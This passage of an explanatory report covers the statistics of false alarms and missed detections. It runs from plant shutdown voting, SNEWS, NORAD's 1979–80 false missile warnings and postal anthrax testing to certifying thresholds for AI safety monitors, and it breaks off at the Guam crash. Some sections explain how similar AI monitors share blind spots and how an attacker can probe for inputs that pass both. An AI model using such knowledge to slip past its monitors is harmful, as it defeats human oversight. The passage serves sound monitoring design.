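| Two of three | 0.04% | one in 6,000 years |

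Two-of-three voting is common because it fails to trip less often than a single channel and nearly eliminates spurious trips. It fails to trip three times as often as either-of-two voting, because any of three pairs of channels could fail together, but only a twenty-fifth as often as one channel. Staff can also take one channel out for testing while the other two keep the plant protected.

### Failures with a common cause

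The figures in the table are correct only if channels fail independently. In a real plant, one frozen pipe can block both pressure sensors, or one technician can set both to the wrong limit. Suppose that 5% of each channel's hidden failures also affect the other channels. If these shared failures occur at a rate of 0.001 a year and the system is tested yearly, they disable it 0.05% of the time. For the either-of-two arrangement, independent failures add only 0.012%, for a total of about 0.06%. Shared failures account for four fifths of this total, which is nearly five times the figure in the table.

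Adding a third channel of the same kind, with any one of the three able to act, would barely help, because it would remove almost all of the 0.012% but none of the 0.05%. A sensor of a different make on a separate pipe might help more if a different person maintains it.

Shared failures also narrow the gap between the arrangements. Two-of-three voting now fails about 0.09% of the time, less than 1.5 times as often as either-of-two. If 5% of spurious trips have a common cause too, two-of-three voting produces one about every 200 years instead of every 6,000.

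The 5% is an assumption, but it is within the 1% to 10% range that engineers commonly use for sensors, often based on a checklist of how well the channels are separated. With yearly tests, common causes produce as many failures of the either-of-two system as independent causes do once the share reaches about 1.3%.

### Dividing the risk in aircraft navigation

Satellite navigation adds time to the specification. An aircraft's receiver has to warn the pilot when its position may be dangerously wrong, and a warning that comes too late is as bad as none. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets these limits in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention:

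| | En route over land | Non-precision approach | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert limit (the largest safe error) | 3.7 km | 556 m | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically |
| Time to alert | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Permitted chance of a larger error without a timely alert | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |
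| Permitted chance of losing the service unexpectedly | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

ICAO calls the third row integrity risk and the fourth continuity risk. False alerts count towards continuity risk, as do equipment failures, because either can leave the pilot without guidance. The range is wide because some airspace is busier than others and some pilots have other navigation aids.

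Designers then divide each total among its causes. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour that a faulty satellite signal produces an error beyond the alert limit. To stay within 1 in 10 million, the receiver can fail to give a timely alert for at most one in 1,000 such faults. When close to the ground, it has only six seconds to give the alert. With more time, it can compare several measurements before deciding, which makes it easier to avoid false alerts without missing real faults.

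Over a 150-second final approach, ICAO's permitted chance of losing the service adds up to about 8 in 100,000, which is 400 times the permitted chance of an undetected dangerous error. ICAO accepts more interruptions because a pilot who gets an alert can usually climb away and try again.

### One false alert a century

Protective systems usually have several channels monitoring the same plant. The SuperNova Early Warning System (SNEWS) combines detectors thousands of kilometres apart. When a massive star collapses, it releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost unhindered. They reach Earth hours before the explosion's light, early enough for astronomers to prepare their telescopes. Antonioli, Fienberg and colleagues set the limit at one false alert to astronomers per century in *SNEWS*, a 2004 technical description of the network.

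No single detector could promise that. SNEWS allows each one up to one false alarm a week, and sends an automatic alert only if at least two raise an alarm within ten seconds of each other. If two detectors each give *r* independent false alarms a year, and the window is τ years long, the number of chance coincidences is:

coincidences per year = 2*r*²τ

The factor of 2 accounts for either detector coming first. With *r* at 52 and τ at ten seconds, the two coincide by chance about once in 580 years. Four detectors form six pairs, so a chance coincidence between any two of them occurs about once a century.

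*SNEWS 2.0* (2020) lists seven detectors in the network. If each had one false alarm a week, their 21 pairs would produce a false alert about every 28 years. To reduce that to one a century, each detector could have only about one false alarm every 13 days. The network could also wait for three detectors to agree. *Supernova Detection at SNOLAB* (2024) estimates that three out of five would agree by chance once in a few million years, which matches the formula. It also estimates that two out of five would agree by chance about once a century, which looks too optimistic because the formula gives once every 58 years.

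More detectors also mean fewer misses. If each detector works 90% of the time and would notice any supernova in our galaxy while working, two detectors are both working only 81% of the time, but with four detectors, at least two are working 99.6% of the time.

The limit is less strict than it sounds, because supernovae are rare. *The SNEWS 2.0 Alert Software for the Coincident Detection of Neutrinos* (Kara, Torres-Lara and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 1.63 per century in the Milky Way. If a network detected all of them and gave one false alert a century, about 62% of its alerts would be real.

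Independence between detectors matters even more here than in a chemical plant. A detector with one false alarm a week produces about 5,200 in a century. If the cause of just one of those also set off a second detector, that shared false alarm would use up the whole limit.

Antonioli and colleagues describe a 2001 test of whether detectors raise alarms independently. For about two months, detectors in Japan, Canada and Italy ran with lowered thresholds that gave between 10 and 100 alarms a day, and the network used a wider coincidence window of 400 seconds. To estimate how many coincidences chance would produce, the researchers shifted one detector's alarm times by various amounts, up to 150 hours, and recounted. The three pairs of detectors had produced 30, 149 and 52 coincidences, compared with averages of 25, 134 and 46 in the shifted records. The differences were within the normal scatter.

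This rules out a strong connection between the detectors. But with only a few hundred alarms from each, the test could not have detected a shared cause behind one alarm in 100, let alone one in 5,200. Alarms at a low threshold are also mostly random noise and may be a poor guide to the rarer ones at the normal setting. The better argument against a connection is that the detectors use different materials and lie on different continents. Antonioli and colleagues could think of no plausible natural event, not even an earthquake, that would set off two of them together, though they took the possibility of hackers more seriously.

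SNEWS also guards against detectors that start to malfunction. If a detector has recently exceeded its alarm limit, any coincidence involving it goes to the experimenters for checking instead of straight to astronomers. Antonioli and colleagues calculated that this rule would hold back about 4% of true alerts even if every detector kept to one false alarm a week. Checking would take at least 20 minutes, whereas an automatic alert takes at most five.

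According to Kara and colleagues, the network had reported no coincidence since it became fully operational in July 2005. That is consistent with the limit, though 19 years is too short a period to confirm it. Nobody outside the network can say how likely it is to miss a supernova, because the participating teams agreed to keep their detectors' working hours and false-alarm rates confidential (*Observing the Next Galactic Supernova*, 2013).

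Kara and colleagues recall that in the project's early years, one false alarm would have ended it. They think astronomers would now tolerate some false alarms if each alert came with a confidence level and users could decide how to respond. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) still gives fewer than one false alarm per century as a goal for the new version of the network.

### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

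The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, also relied on agreement between different kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles. NORAD's computers processed the data and sent warnings to three other US command posts, including the one at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

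*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US General Accounting Office, identifies two separate faults behind the most serious false warnings. On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into the live computers, which reported a mass attack. The second fault affected messages that NORAD sent constantly to check that its communication lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty component in the communications equipment changed some of the zeros to twos. It happened again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error.

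*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the command posts recognised the June warnings as false. Data from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles went directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD's computers. The direct displays showed no launches. The numbers in the warnings differed between posts and followed no pattern that an attack would produce. Within minutes the staff concluded that the warning data were wrong, but bomber crews had already started their engines.

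In November 1979 the staff had fewer clues that the warning was false, because a test scenario is designed to look like an attack. It therefore mattered even more that the other sensors detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, about a night when an aide called the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. Accounts differ on which of the false warnings this was.

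In these cases, the sensors worked correctly. The errors arose in the equipment that processed and relayed their data, so requiring more sensors to agree would not have prevented them. A second data route that bypassed NORAD's computers did help. The supernova network has a similar weak point in its central server, which is one reason its designers worried about hackers.

The check also depended on nothing else happening at the same time. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences in 18 months, or about one every four days, to evaluate launches or other detections that might have threatened North America. If these came at random, the chance of one falling in the same hour as a false warning was about 1%. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the error.

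GAO considered the faults preventable. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, gave the line checks a different format from attack warnings, and installed a display of what it was sending to others. Hart and Goldwater report that the Strategic Air Command's duty officer previously had to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under a new rule, he usually had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data first. In effect, the command moved from acting on either source towards requiring both, and accepted a greater risk of delay in a real attack in exchange for fewer false alerts.

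GAO testified in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the causes it knew of but that false events were still occurring.

### Screening in stages

NORAD also limited the harm from false warnings by responding in steps. A routine conference involved only duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater count more than 3,800 routine conferences, four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences between January 1979 and June 1980.

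Many detection systems work in a similar way. A cheap test examines every case, and only those it flags go on to a slower or more expensive one. This is both-of-two voting, except that the second detector never sees most of the cases. If *d*₁ is the first test's detection rate and *d*₂ is the second's among the dangerous cases it receives, then:

overall detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂

The overall false-positive rate is likewise the product of the two tests' rates, and this is why staging removes so many false alarms.

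In Cazares's example with two cargo scanners, the second has to examine only about 6% of the cargo. If the second scanner costs ten times as much per item, using both in sequence costs 84% less than using only the second on all of it.

The fall from 90% to 88% understates how much detection is lost by staging. The second scanner recognises 98% of the threats it receives, so if it did equally well on all the cargo, it would find about 98 of the 100. Staging therefore finds about ten fewer threats than the second scanner would alone, and nearly all of them are lost at the first stage. Cazares notes that items the first scanner clears go straight onto the aircraft, so nothing later can correct its misses. The loss would be smaller if the threats that the first scanner missed were also hard for the second.

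Designers can reduce the loss by lowering the first threshold, but this sends more cases to the expensive second test. The detector whose harmless scores average 0 and whose dangerous scores average 2 has to pass on 24% of the harmless cases in order to pass on 90% of the dangerous ones. To pass on 99% of the dangerous cases, it has to pass on 63% of the harmless ones, so the second test has to examine nearly two thirds of all cases. A first stage therefore needs a good ROC curve as well as a low price. Some developers of AI monitors use two stages for the same reason and face the same trade-off.

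Staging also takes time, which matters little for cargo on the ground but a great deal for a missile from a nearby submarine.

### When the detectors are similar AI models

A company could have two AI models read every action that an AI agent takes. Suppose each model misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. What the second model adds depends on how often the two make the same mistake:

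| | No connection between errors | Half of each model's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either objects: misses | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Alarm if either objects: false alarms | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Alarm only if both object: misses | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Alarm only if both object: false alarms | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

Shared errors remove the benefit of requiring both models to object. When the models share half of their errors, this rule produces 50 times as many false alarms as it would if their errors were independent.

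Two models are likely to share errors. They may have learned from much of the same text, or one may be a modified copy of the other. They usually read the same record of what the agent did, and if that record leaves out the decisive fact, neither can find it. Some cases are also harder for any reader. Running one model twice helps even less, because the second run can correct only errors that vary randomly between runs.

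Even very different reviewers can share errors. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the human testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI classifier allowed. If their decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. Two models of the same family have more in common than a person and a classifier, so their errors probably overlap more.

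Deliberate attacks are worse than accidental failures, such as a frozen pipe, because an attacker can search for a weakness that two models share by trying inputs until one gets past both.

Developers should therefore not multiply the error rates of two similar models to get a combined rate. They should measure how often the second model catches dangerous cases that the first missed, and how often it repeats the first one's false alarms. Until they have those measurements, it is prudent to assume that the second model adds little. A detector that uses different information would be a better addition. For example, one monitor could read the agent's messages while another checked which files and network addresses the agent had actually used, much as NORAD compared the heat of a rocket motor with a radar echo.

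## Testing whether a target is met and reporting the result

A system can pass a test by luck. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 of them. A test result should therefore include an upper limit on the true error rate, and that limit depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials on harmless cases. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

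(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system makes no errors in n independent sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 sessions without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without an error.

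A tester can allow some false alarms, but then needs more trials. The last column of the table gives the chance of passing for a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit.

| False alarms allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system at 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

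The shortest test saves time, but it fails most systems whose true rate is half the target. A supplier whose product fails may be tempted to run the test again. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, each 3,000-trial test has a 5% chance of a clean result, so ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one, which would mislead a buyer who saw only that attempt.

Estimating a rate takes more trials than showing that it is below a limit. When *p* is small, the number of false alarms in *n* trials averages *np*, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. For that margin to be half the average:

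1.96√(*np*) = 0.5*np*, which gives *np* ≈ 15

A tester needs about 15/*p* trials to estimate a false-alarm rate *p* to within 50%, or 15,000 trials for a rate of 0.1%. Narrowing the margin to 10% would take about 384,000 trials. The 50% is approximate, because a test that produces 15 false alarms is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 8 to 25.

The rule of three also works for time and area. *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* covers how much ground to include in a test. If a mine detector gives no false alarms over 30 hectares, its true rate could still be as high as one per ten hectares. The supernova network has had no false alerts in 19 years, but its true rate could still be as high as about 16 a century. Confirming its limit of one a century in this way would take 300 years without a false alert.

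All these figures assume that the trials are independent. If a tester makes 3,000 cases by rewording 300 original ones ten times each, and the system treats every version alike, the test counts as 300 trials and the upper bound is 1% rather than 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to misses. To show a detection rate above 95%, a system has to catch 59 out of 59 dangerous cases. Testers usually have far fewer dangerous cases than harmless ones, so they often know the detection rate less precisely than the false-positive rate.

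### Eight million tests for anthrax

After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the Postal Service attached detectors to its mail-cancelling machines. Its *Biohazard Detection System (BDS) Briefing Sheet* describes how they work. A hood draws in air from the point where the machine first pinches the letters, and the detector collects particles from that air in sterile water for an hour. It then tests for anthrax DNA using a polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA until there is enough to identify. The test takes about 30 minutes. A match sets off the building's alarm, and everyone leaves. Staff hold the mail and warn other facilities that handled it or were about to, and an outside laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from the sample.

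The Postal Service released requirements for a pilot biohazard detection system in April 2002. NALC's *How the Biohazard Detection System was developed*, an account from the letter carriers' union, describes the system as designed for "the highest possible level of detection". No test can show whether the system met that target, because the phrase gives no detection rate. The account also gives no permitted false-positive rate, although it reports that there were no false positives in a 30-day trial at 15 sites in 2003.

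Later counts were also zero. They come from Mailing Systems Technology's *Protecting Our Nation*, BioWorld, Security Today's *Cepheid, Northrop Grumman Enter Into Agreement for Purchase of Anthrax Test Cartridges* (2007), and a press release from the main contractor, Northrop Grumman (2009). The table applies the rule of three to show what each count could prove, assuming two million tests a year. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Biohazard Detection System Consumables* (2006) implies roughly that number, with 946 machines averaging 6.9 tests a day on 312 days a year.

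| Source | Tests without a false positive | 95% upper bound per test | False alarms a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Postal Service | 2,000 | 0.15% | 3,000 |
| Mailing Systems Technology | 15,000 | 0.02% | 400 |
| BioWorld | 300,000 | 0.001% | 20 |
| Security Today | 5.2 million | 0.00006% | about 1 |
| Northrop Grumman | 8 million | 0.00004% | fewer than 1 |

The Postal Service called the 2003 trial very successful, but 2,000 tests without a false positive could not rule out eight needless evacuations a day across the country. The eight million tests are much stronger evidence, but that count comes from the company that sold the system, and the 5.2 million figure comes from the chief executive of the company that made the test cartridges. A Postal Service official gave these claims some support, testifying at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2005) that all the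 false positives in the Washington area since 2001 had occurred at other agencies.

A count of zero also depends on how "false positive" is defined. When BioWatch, a federal programme that samples city air for germs, raised mistaken alerts, officials argued that these were not false positives because the system had detected something real but harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that GAO disagreed.

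According to Semiconductor Digest (2004), the Postal Service delayed the national roll-out of its anthrax testing because results at several pilot sites were inconclusive. An inconclusive test cannot produce a false positive, but it would miss any anthrax present. Counting it as a clean test makes the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

Many detectors also kept running while the mail machine was idle or under repair. The USPS Office of Inspector General, concerned about the $26.74 of supplies used in each test, found that 2.09 tests per machine per day were unnecessary. With little fresh dust in the air, these tests were probably less likely to give a false positive. If they made up the same share of all eight million tests, about 30%, excluding them would raise the upper bound on the false-positive rate from about 0.4 to 0.5 per million. The difference hardly matters here, but including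 such tests in a trial of 2,000 could hide a serious problem.

The most important missing figure is the detection rate, because a detector that could not recognise anthrax would also have completed eight million tests without a false positive. The Postal Service reports that a government work group ran its own tests and judged the system the best available, but that ranking does not show how often the system detects anthrax when it is present.

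An episode described at the 2005 hearing shows why the rate matters. Investigators sampled a mail facility in Wallingford, Connecticut, three times without finding anthrax, then found it on the fourth attempt after tracing a dead woman's mail to one bin on one machine. If each round had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of three failures in a row would be less than 1%. The early rounds must have been much less sensitive than that, or all shared the same weakness. GAO's witness, Keith Rhodes, argued that agencies should validate every step from collecting a sample to analysing it, so that officials who declare a building clean can also state how confident they are.

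### What to report for each test

A reader needs seven facts to judge a claim about false alarms. The postal record supplies most of them:

| What to state | Postal detectors in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | More than 8 million |
| Number of false alarms | None |
| Unit of counting | One test of about an hour's air at one machine |
| Source of the cases | Mail machines in normal use, some of them idle |
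| Threshold, and when it was fixed | A DNA match; the briefing sheet gives no numerical limit or date |
| Interval | 0 to about 0.4 per million |
| Detection rate at the same threshold | Unknown from these tests |

A developer who makes changes after seeing test results can select a result that was good by chance. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true false-positive rate of 5%, on separate sets of 59 harmless cases. There is a 63% chance that at least one version produces no false positives, and the company could present that version as having a rate below 5%. To prevent this, the company can first choose one version and one threshold, then test them on cases not used to make that choice.

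Both error rates must be measured at the same threshold. The detector whose harmless scores average 0 and whose dangerous scores average 2 has a detection rate of 98% at one threshold and a false-positive rate of 2% at another. Quoting these two figures together would describe a much better detector, one whose averages are about four standard deviations apart.

### Why AUROC is not an error rate

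Research papers on AI monitors often summarise performance with a single number, the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = P(dangerous score > harmless score) + ½P(the two are equal)

The formula contains no threshold. It averages over every pair, including many that are irrelevant to an operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms. The detector with averages of 0 and 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 and catches 64% of dangerous cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. A second detector could have the same AUROC by scoring 8% of harmless cases above every dangerous case and the other 92% below every dangerous case. At a false-positive rate of 5%, its threshold would have to lie above every dangerous case, so it would catch none of them.

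A real monitor came close to this. The activation monitor in Gao's audit had an AUROC of 0.92, but it missed all 38 unsafe cases at its 5% setting and detected four of them at its 10% setting.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can be less useful. In a test of monitors that predict whether a model will refuse a request, Gao trained one version to perform well at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was exploratory, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%. AUROC helps show whether a score contains any information about danger, but an operator needs the false-positive and false-negative rates at the chosen threshold.

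### Certifying a threshold for an AI monitor

Gao sets thresholds with a method closely related to the rule of three. The simplest version runs *m* independent harmless cases through the monitor and places the threshold at the highest score among them. A new harmless case then causes a false alarm only if it scores higher than all *m*. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds a ceiling α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less:

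*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

A 5% ceiling therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases, and a 10% ceiling needs at least 29. By the same formula, a 1% ceiling needs 299 and a 0.1% ceiling needs nearly 3,000. A case is whatever unit the operator uses to calculate the false-alarm rate, such as a set of ten attempts at one task.

For one benchmark, in which an agent used business software through a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify any threshold at either 5% or 10%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao rightly does not count its lack of false alarms as success.

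Testing with only the minimum number of harmless cases also lowers the detection rate, because the threshold has to be as high as the highest-scoring harmless case. With more cases, the tester can use the second-highest score, then the third, and so on. Gao used the 12th-highest of 372 in one benchmark. For the detector with averages of 0 and 2, certifying a 5% false-positive ceiling with 59 cases would typically give a detection rate of about 40%. With 372 cases, the rate would be about 56%, compared with 64% if the tester knew the exact distribution of harmless scores.

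The most troubling result comes from the benchmark with the 38 unsafe cases. Gao had 100 harmless cases for setting thresholds, enough to use the fifth-highest score for the 10% ceiling. About 5% of new cases should score above that, or roughly four of the 75 in the test. Instead, a monitor reading activations gave 14 false alarms (18.7%), and one combining activations with the visible text gave 15 (20.0%). A third monitor, which used no activations, also gave 15. (The monitor with the AUROC of 0.92 was not among them and gave none.)

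Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the two sets of cases came from the same distribution. The model, software and thresholds had not changed, but the two sets involved different user tasks, and the test tasks evidently produced higher scores. With only 75 cases, the true rates are uncertain, but the 95% intervals run from about 11% to about 30%, entirely above the ceiling.

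### Conformal calibration for whole sequences

A large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, produces an answer in steps, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to give a false alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test a simple way to limit false alarms over a whole sequence. A second model gives each step a safety score, with low scores meaning danger, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. To keep the false-alarm rate per sequence below a limit ε, the tester does the following:

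1. Collect *n* harmless sequences and record the lowest score in each.
2. For any candidate λ, count the *k* sequences whose lowest score is below it.
3. Choose the highest λ for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than ε.

The extra 1 stands for the next sequence. If that sequence comes from the same source as the others, its lowest score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 lowest scores. The chance that it is one of the *k* + 1 lowest, and so sets off an alarm, is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 99 harmless sequences and a limit of 5%, λ can be high enough to flag four of them. Statisticians call this conformal calibration. It works however strongly the steps within a sequence depend on one another, because it uses only the lowest score from each sequence.

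The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of sequences the tester might have collected, so the true rate for any one threshold can exceed the limit. With 99 sequences, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is about 44%, but the chance that it exceeds 10% is only about 2.5%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This version usually needs more data and detects less. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee is possible with 19 harmless sequences, whereas Gao's guarantee with 95% confidence needs 59.

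In experiments on mathematical problems and harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits. They also tended to flag bad answers earlier than a more complicated method, and in the mathematics test they did so after about half of the steps. Detection depended on the quality of the scores. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset with a scorer trained for the task, but never caught as many as 80% in another with a general-purpose scorer. When the researchers replaced a specialised mathematics scorer with the answering model's own confidence, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%. A tester can use the same procedure to limit misses instead, but then has no guarantee on false alarms.

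Both versions assume that the calibration sequences are exchangeable with those the monitor processes in use, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails when the monitor's traffic changes. Suppose harmless scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, higher scores indicate more danger, and a threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false-positive rate. If new users' harmless work looks slightly more suspicious and raises the average to 0.5, the false-positive rate rises to 12.6%, while the certified rate remains 5%.

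### Testing again after a change

Which tests a developer has to repeat depends on what has changed. If there are new users or new kinds of work, the developer needs new harmless cases, because the old ones no longer represent the traffic. If there is a new version of the monitored model, the developer needs both new harmless cases and new dangerous ones, because the new version may misbehave in different ways. A monitor that reads internal activations may also need retraining, because the same activations can mean something else in the new version.

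Even a change in the mix of tasks can change the false-positive rate. At the 5% setting in Gao's audit, the monitor without activations gave two false alarms, both in tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging program. That is a false-positive rate of 14% on harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% on all harmless cases. Two false alarms are too few to establish a difference, but a company whose agents work mainly in Slack should not rely on the overall figure.

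The number of times an agent may retry a task changes what counts as one case. When Gao recalculated the results for one attempt per task instead of ten, with a new threshold, the same monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting instead of 2 of 38. Both samples are small, but a company that lets its agents retry failed tasks needs a test that includes the retries.

Repeated certification increases the chance of exceeding the limit at least once. If a company recalibrates its monitor every month, and each new threshold has a 5% chance of producing a false-positive rate above the limit, the chance that at least one of the 12 does so in a year is about 46%. Gao notes that a single guarantee does not cover a series of redeployments. To keep the chance for the whole year below 5%, the company could allow about a 0.4% chance of error each month. For a 5% ceiling on the false-positive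 rate, this raises the minimum number of harmless cases needed from 59 to 107.

Collecting harmless cases need not be expensive. When dangerous cases are very rare, a company can run the monitor on 3,000 random sessions of ordinary use and have people examine only the ones it flags. The company can also track the number of alarms each day. If a monitor checks 10,000 harmless sessions a day with a false-positive rate of 1%, it will usually raise 80 to 120 false alarms. A rise to 200 would be obvious within a day, and the company could investigate before the next scheduled test.

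A fall to 20 would be harder to interpret. Users may have switched to simpler work, or the monitor may have stopped recognising anything suspicious, and ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous cases to tell which. The company can find out by inserting dangerous cases in a safe test environment, much as plant staff trip a shutdown valve to test it. With 100 test cases, a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 70% would be unlikely to be chance, but a drop to 87% could easily be.

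## Systems withdrawn, switched off or rebuilt after false alarms

When a warning system gives more false alarms than people will tolerate, its owner may withdraw or rebuild it. If the owner does neither, the people who work with it may switch it off. A withdrawal is usually public, but colleagues and managers may keep relying on an alarm that someone has switched off without telling them.

### Carbon monoxide detectors in Chicago

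Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas, without colour or smell, that comes from faulty furnaces and car exhausts. In October 1994 Chicago became the first major US city to require carbon monoxide detectors in homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbon Monoxide Detectors Mandated*. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies such products, had published a standard for them, UL 2034, in 1992. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *New Standard For Carbon Monoxide Detectors Can Save Hundreds Of Lives*, the standard required detectors to sound before people breathed in a hazardous amount and, to prevent false alarms, to distinguish carbon monoxide from gases such as butane and methane.

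On the night of 21 December 1994, warm and windless weather trapped exhaust fumes close to the ground, and carbon monoxide detectors went off all over Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *Fume Detectors Create Chaos for Chicagoans* reports 1,852 emergency calls in 24 hours, one of which led to a hospital stay. Leer's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Activations* gives about 3,500 alarms and three people in hospital over 48 hours. By either count, fewer than one call or alarm in 1,000 involved someone who needed hospital treatment.

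These were nuisance alarms, set off by real carbon monoxide, but in many homes the level was lower than in the street outside. A test with butane and methane could not have exposed this problem, because it checked whether the detectors mistook other gases for carbon monoxide.

Bizovi, Leikin and colleagues (1998), in *Night of the Sirens*, studied all 777 calls about sounding carbon monoxide detectors that 17 suburban fire departments received between July 1994 and January 1995. The median was three calls a day, but there were 69 on 21 December and 128 on 22 December. Those two days, out of 196, accounted for a quarter of the calls. An average of about four calls a day across 17 departments would have looked manageable. Outdoor carbon monoxide averaged 3 to 4 parts per million (ppm) on those two days, compared with 0.8 ppm over the whole period.

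It is less clear how many of the 777 alarms were false. The fire departments judged 31% to be false and found no cause for another 51%. If all the unexplained alarms were false too, the share would be 83%. About 71% of the crews' indoor readings were 10 ppm or less, but residents may have opened their windows before the crew arrived, so a low reading does not prove the alarm was false. People reported feeling ill in 37 cases.

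The Los Angeles Times reports that three organisations responded within a day. First Alert, a leading manufacturer, accepted that its detectors were too sensitive and offered refunds. UL agreed to make the standard less strict about low levels of gas. The fire department stopped sending crews unless somebody in the home had symptoms of poisoning, and told everyone else to open the windows.

The fire department's change was the quickest because it raised the threshold for a response without altering any detectors, but it was also risky. In a letter to UL, CPSC staff (1997) expressed serious concern about whether people could think clearly enough to diagnose themselves while an alarm was sounding. They wanted the label to tell people to call the fire department first, and expected other changes to the standard to reduce nuisance alarms enough to make this practical.

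On the day of the surge in calls, a faulty furnace in the suburb of Wilmette poisoned nine people. The detector in their home did not sound, so making detectors less sensitive would not have helped them.

UL revised the standard in August 1995 and again in 1997. The Town of Carlisle's *General Information*, advice from a town in Massachusetts, lists the longest delays permitted before an alarm:

| Before the 1997 revision | After it |
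|---|---|
| 90 minutes at 100 ppm | 189 minutes at 70 ppm |
| 35 minutes at 200 ppm | 50 minutes at 150 ppm |
| 15 minutes at 400 ppm | 15 minutes at 400 ppm |

These delays hardly changed. Interpolating between the new figures gives roughly 100 minutes at 100 ppm, compared with 90 before. A maximum delay limits missed alarms but not false ones, so the 1997 version also required detectors to ignore low concentrations.

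A standard for new models does not guarantee that the detectors in people's homes work. In 1999 the manufacturer Kidde recalled a million carbon monoxide detectors. The Los Angeles Times' *1 Million Carbon Monoxide Detectors to Be Recalled* reports that most units of one model, which had sold 350,000, failed to sound, and that the other model often sounded late. The article does not connect these faults with the revised standard, but householders used to complaining about false alarms would have had no reason to complain about a detector that stayed silent.

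### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles short of the airport on the US island of Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a system designed to warn of such a crash had been almost entirely switched off for two and a half years.

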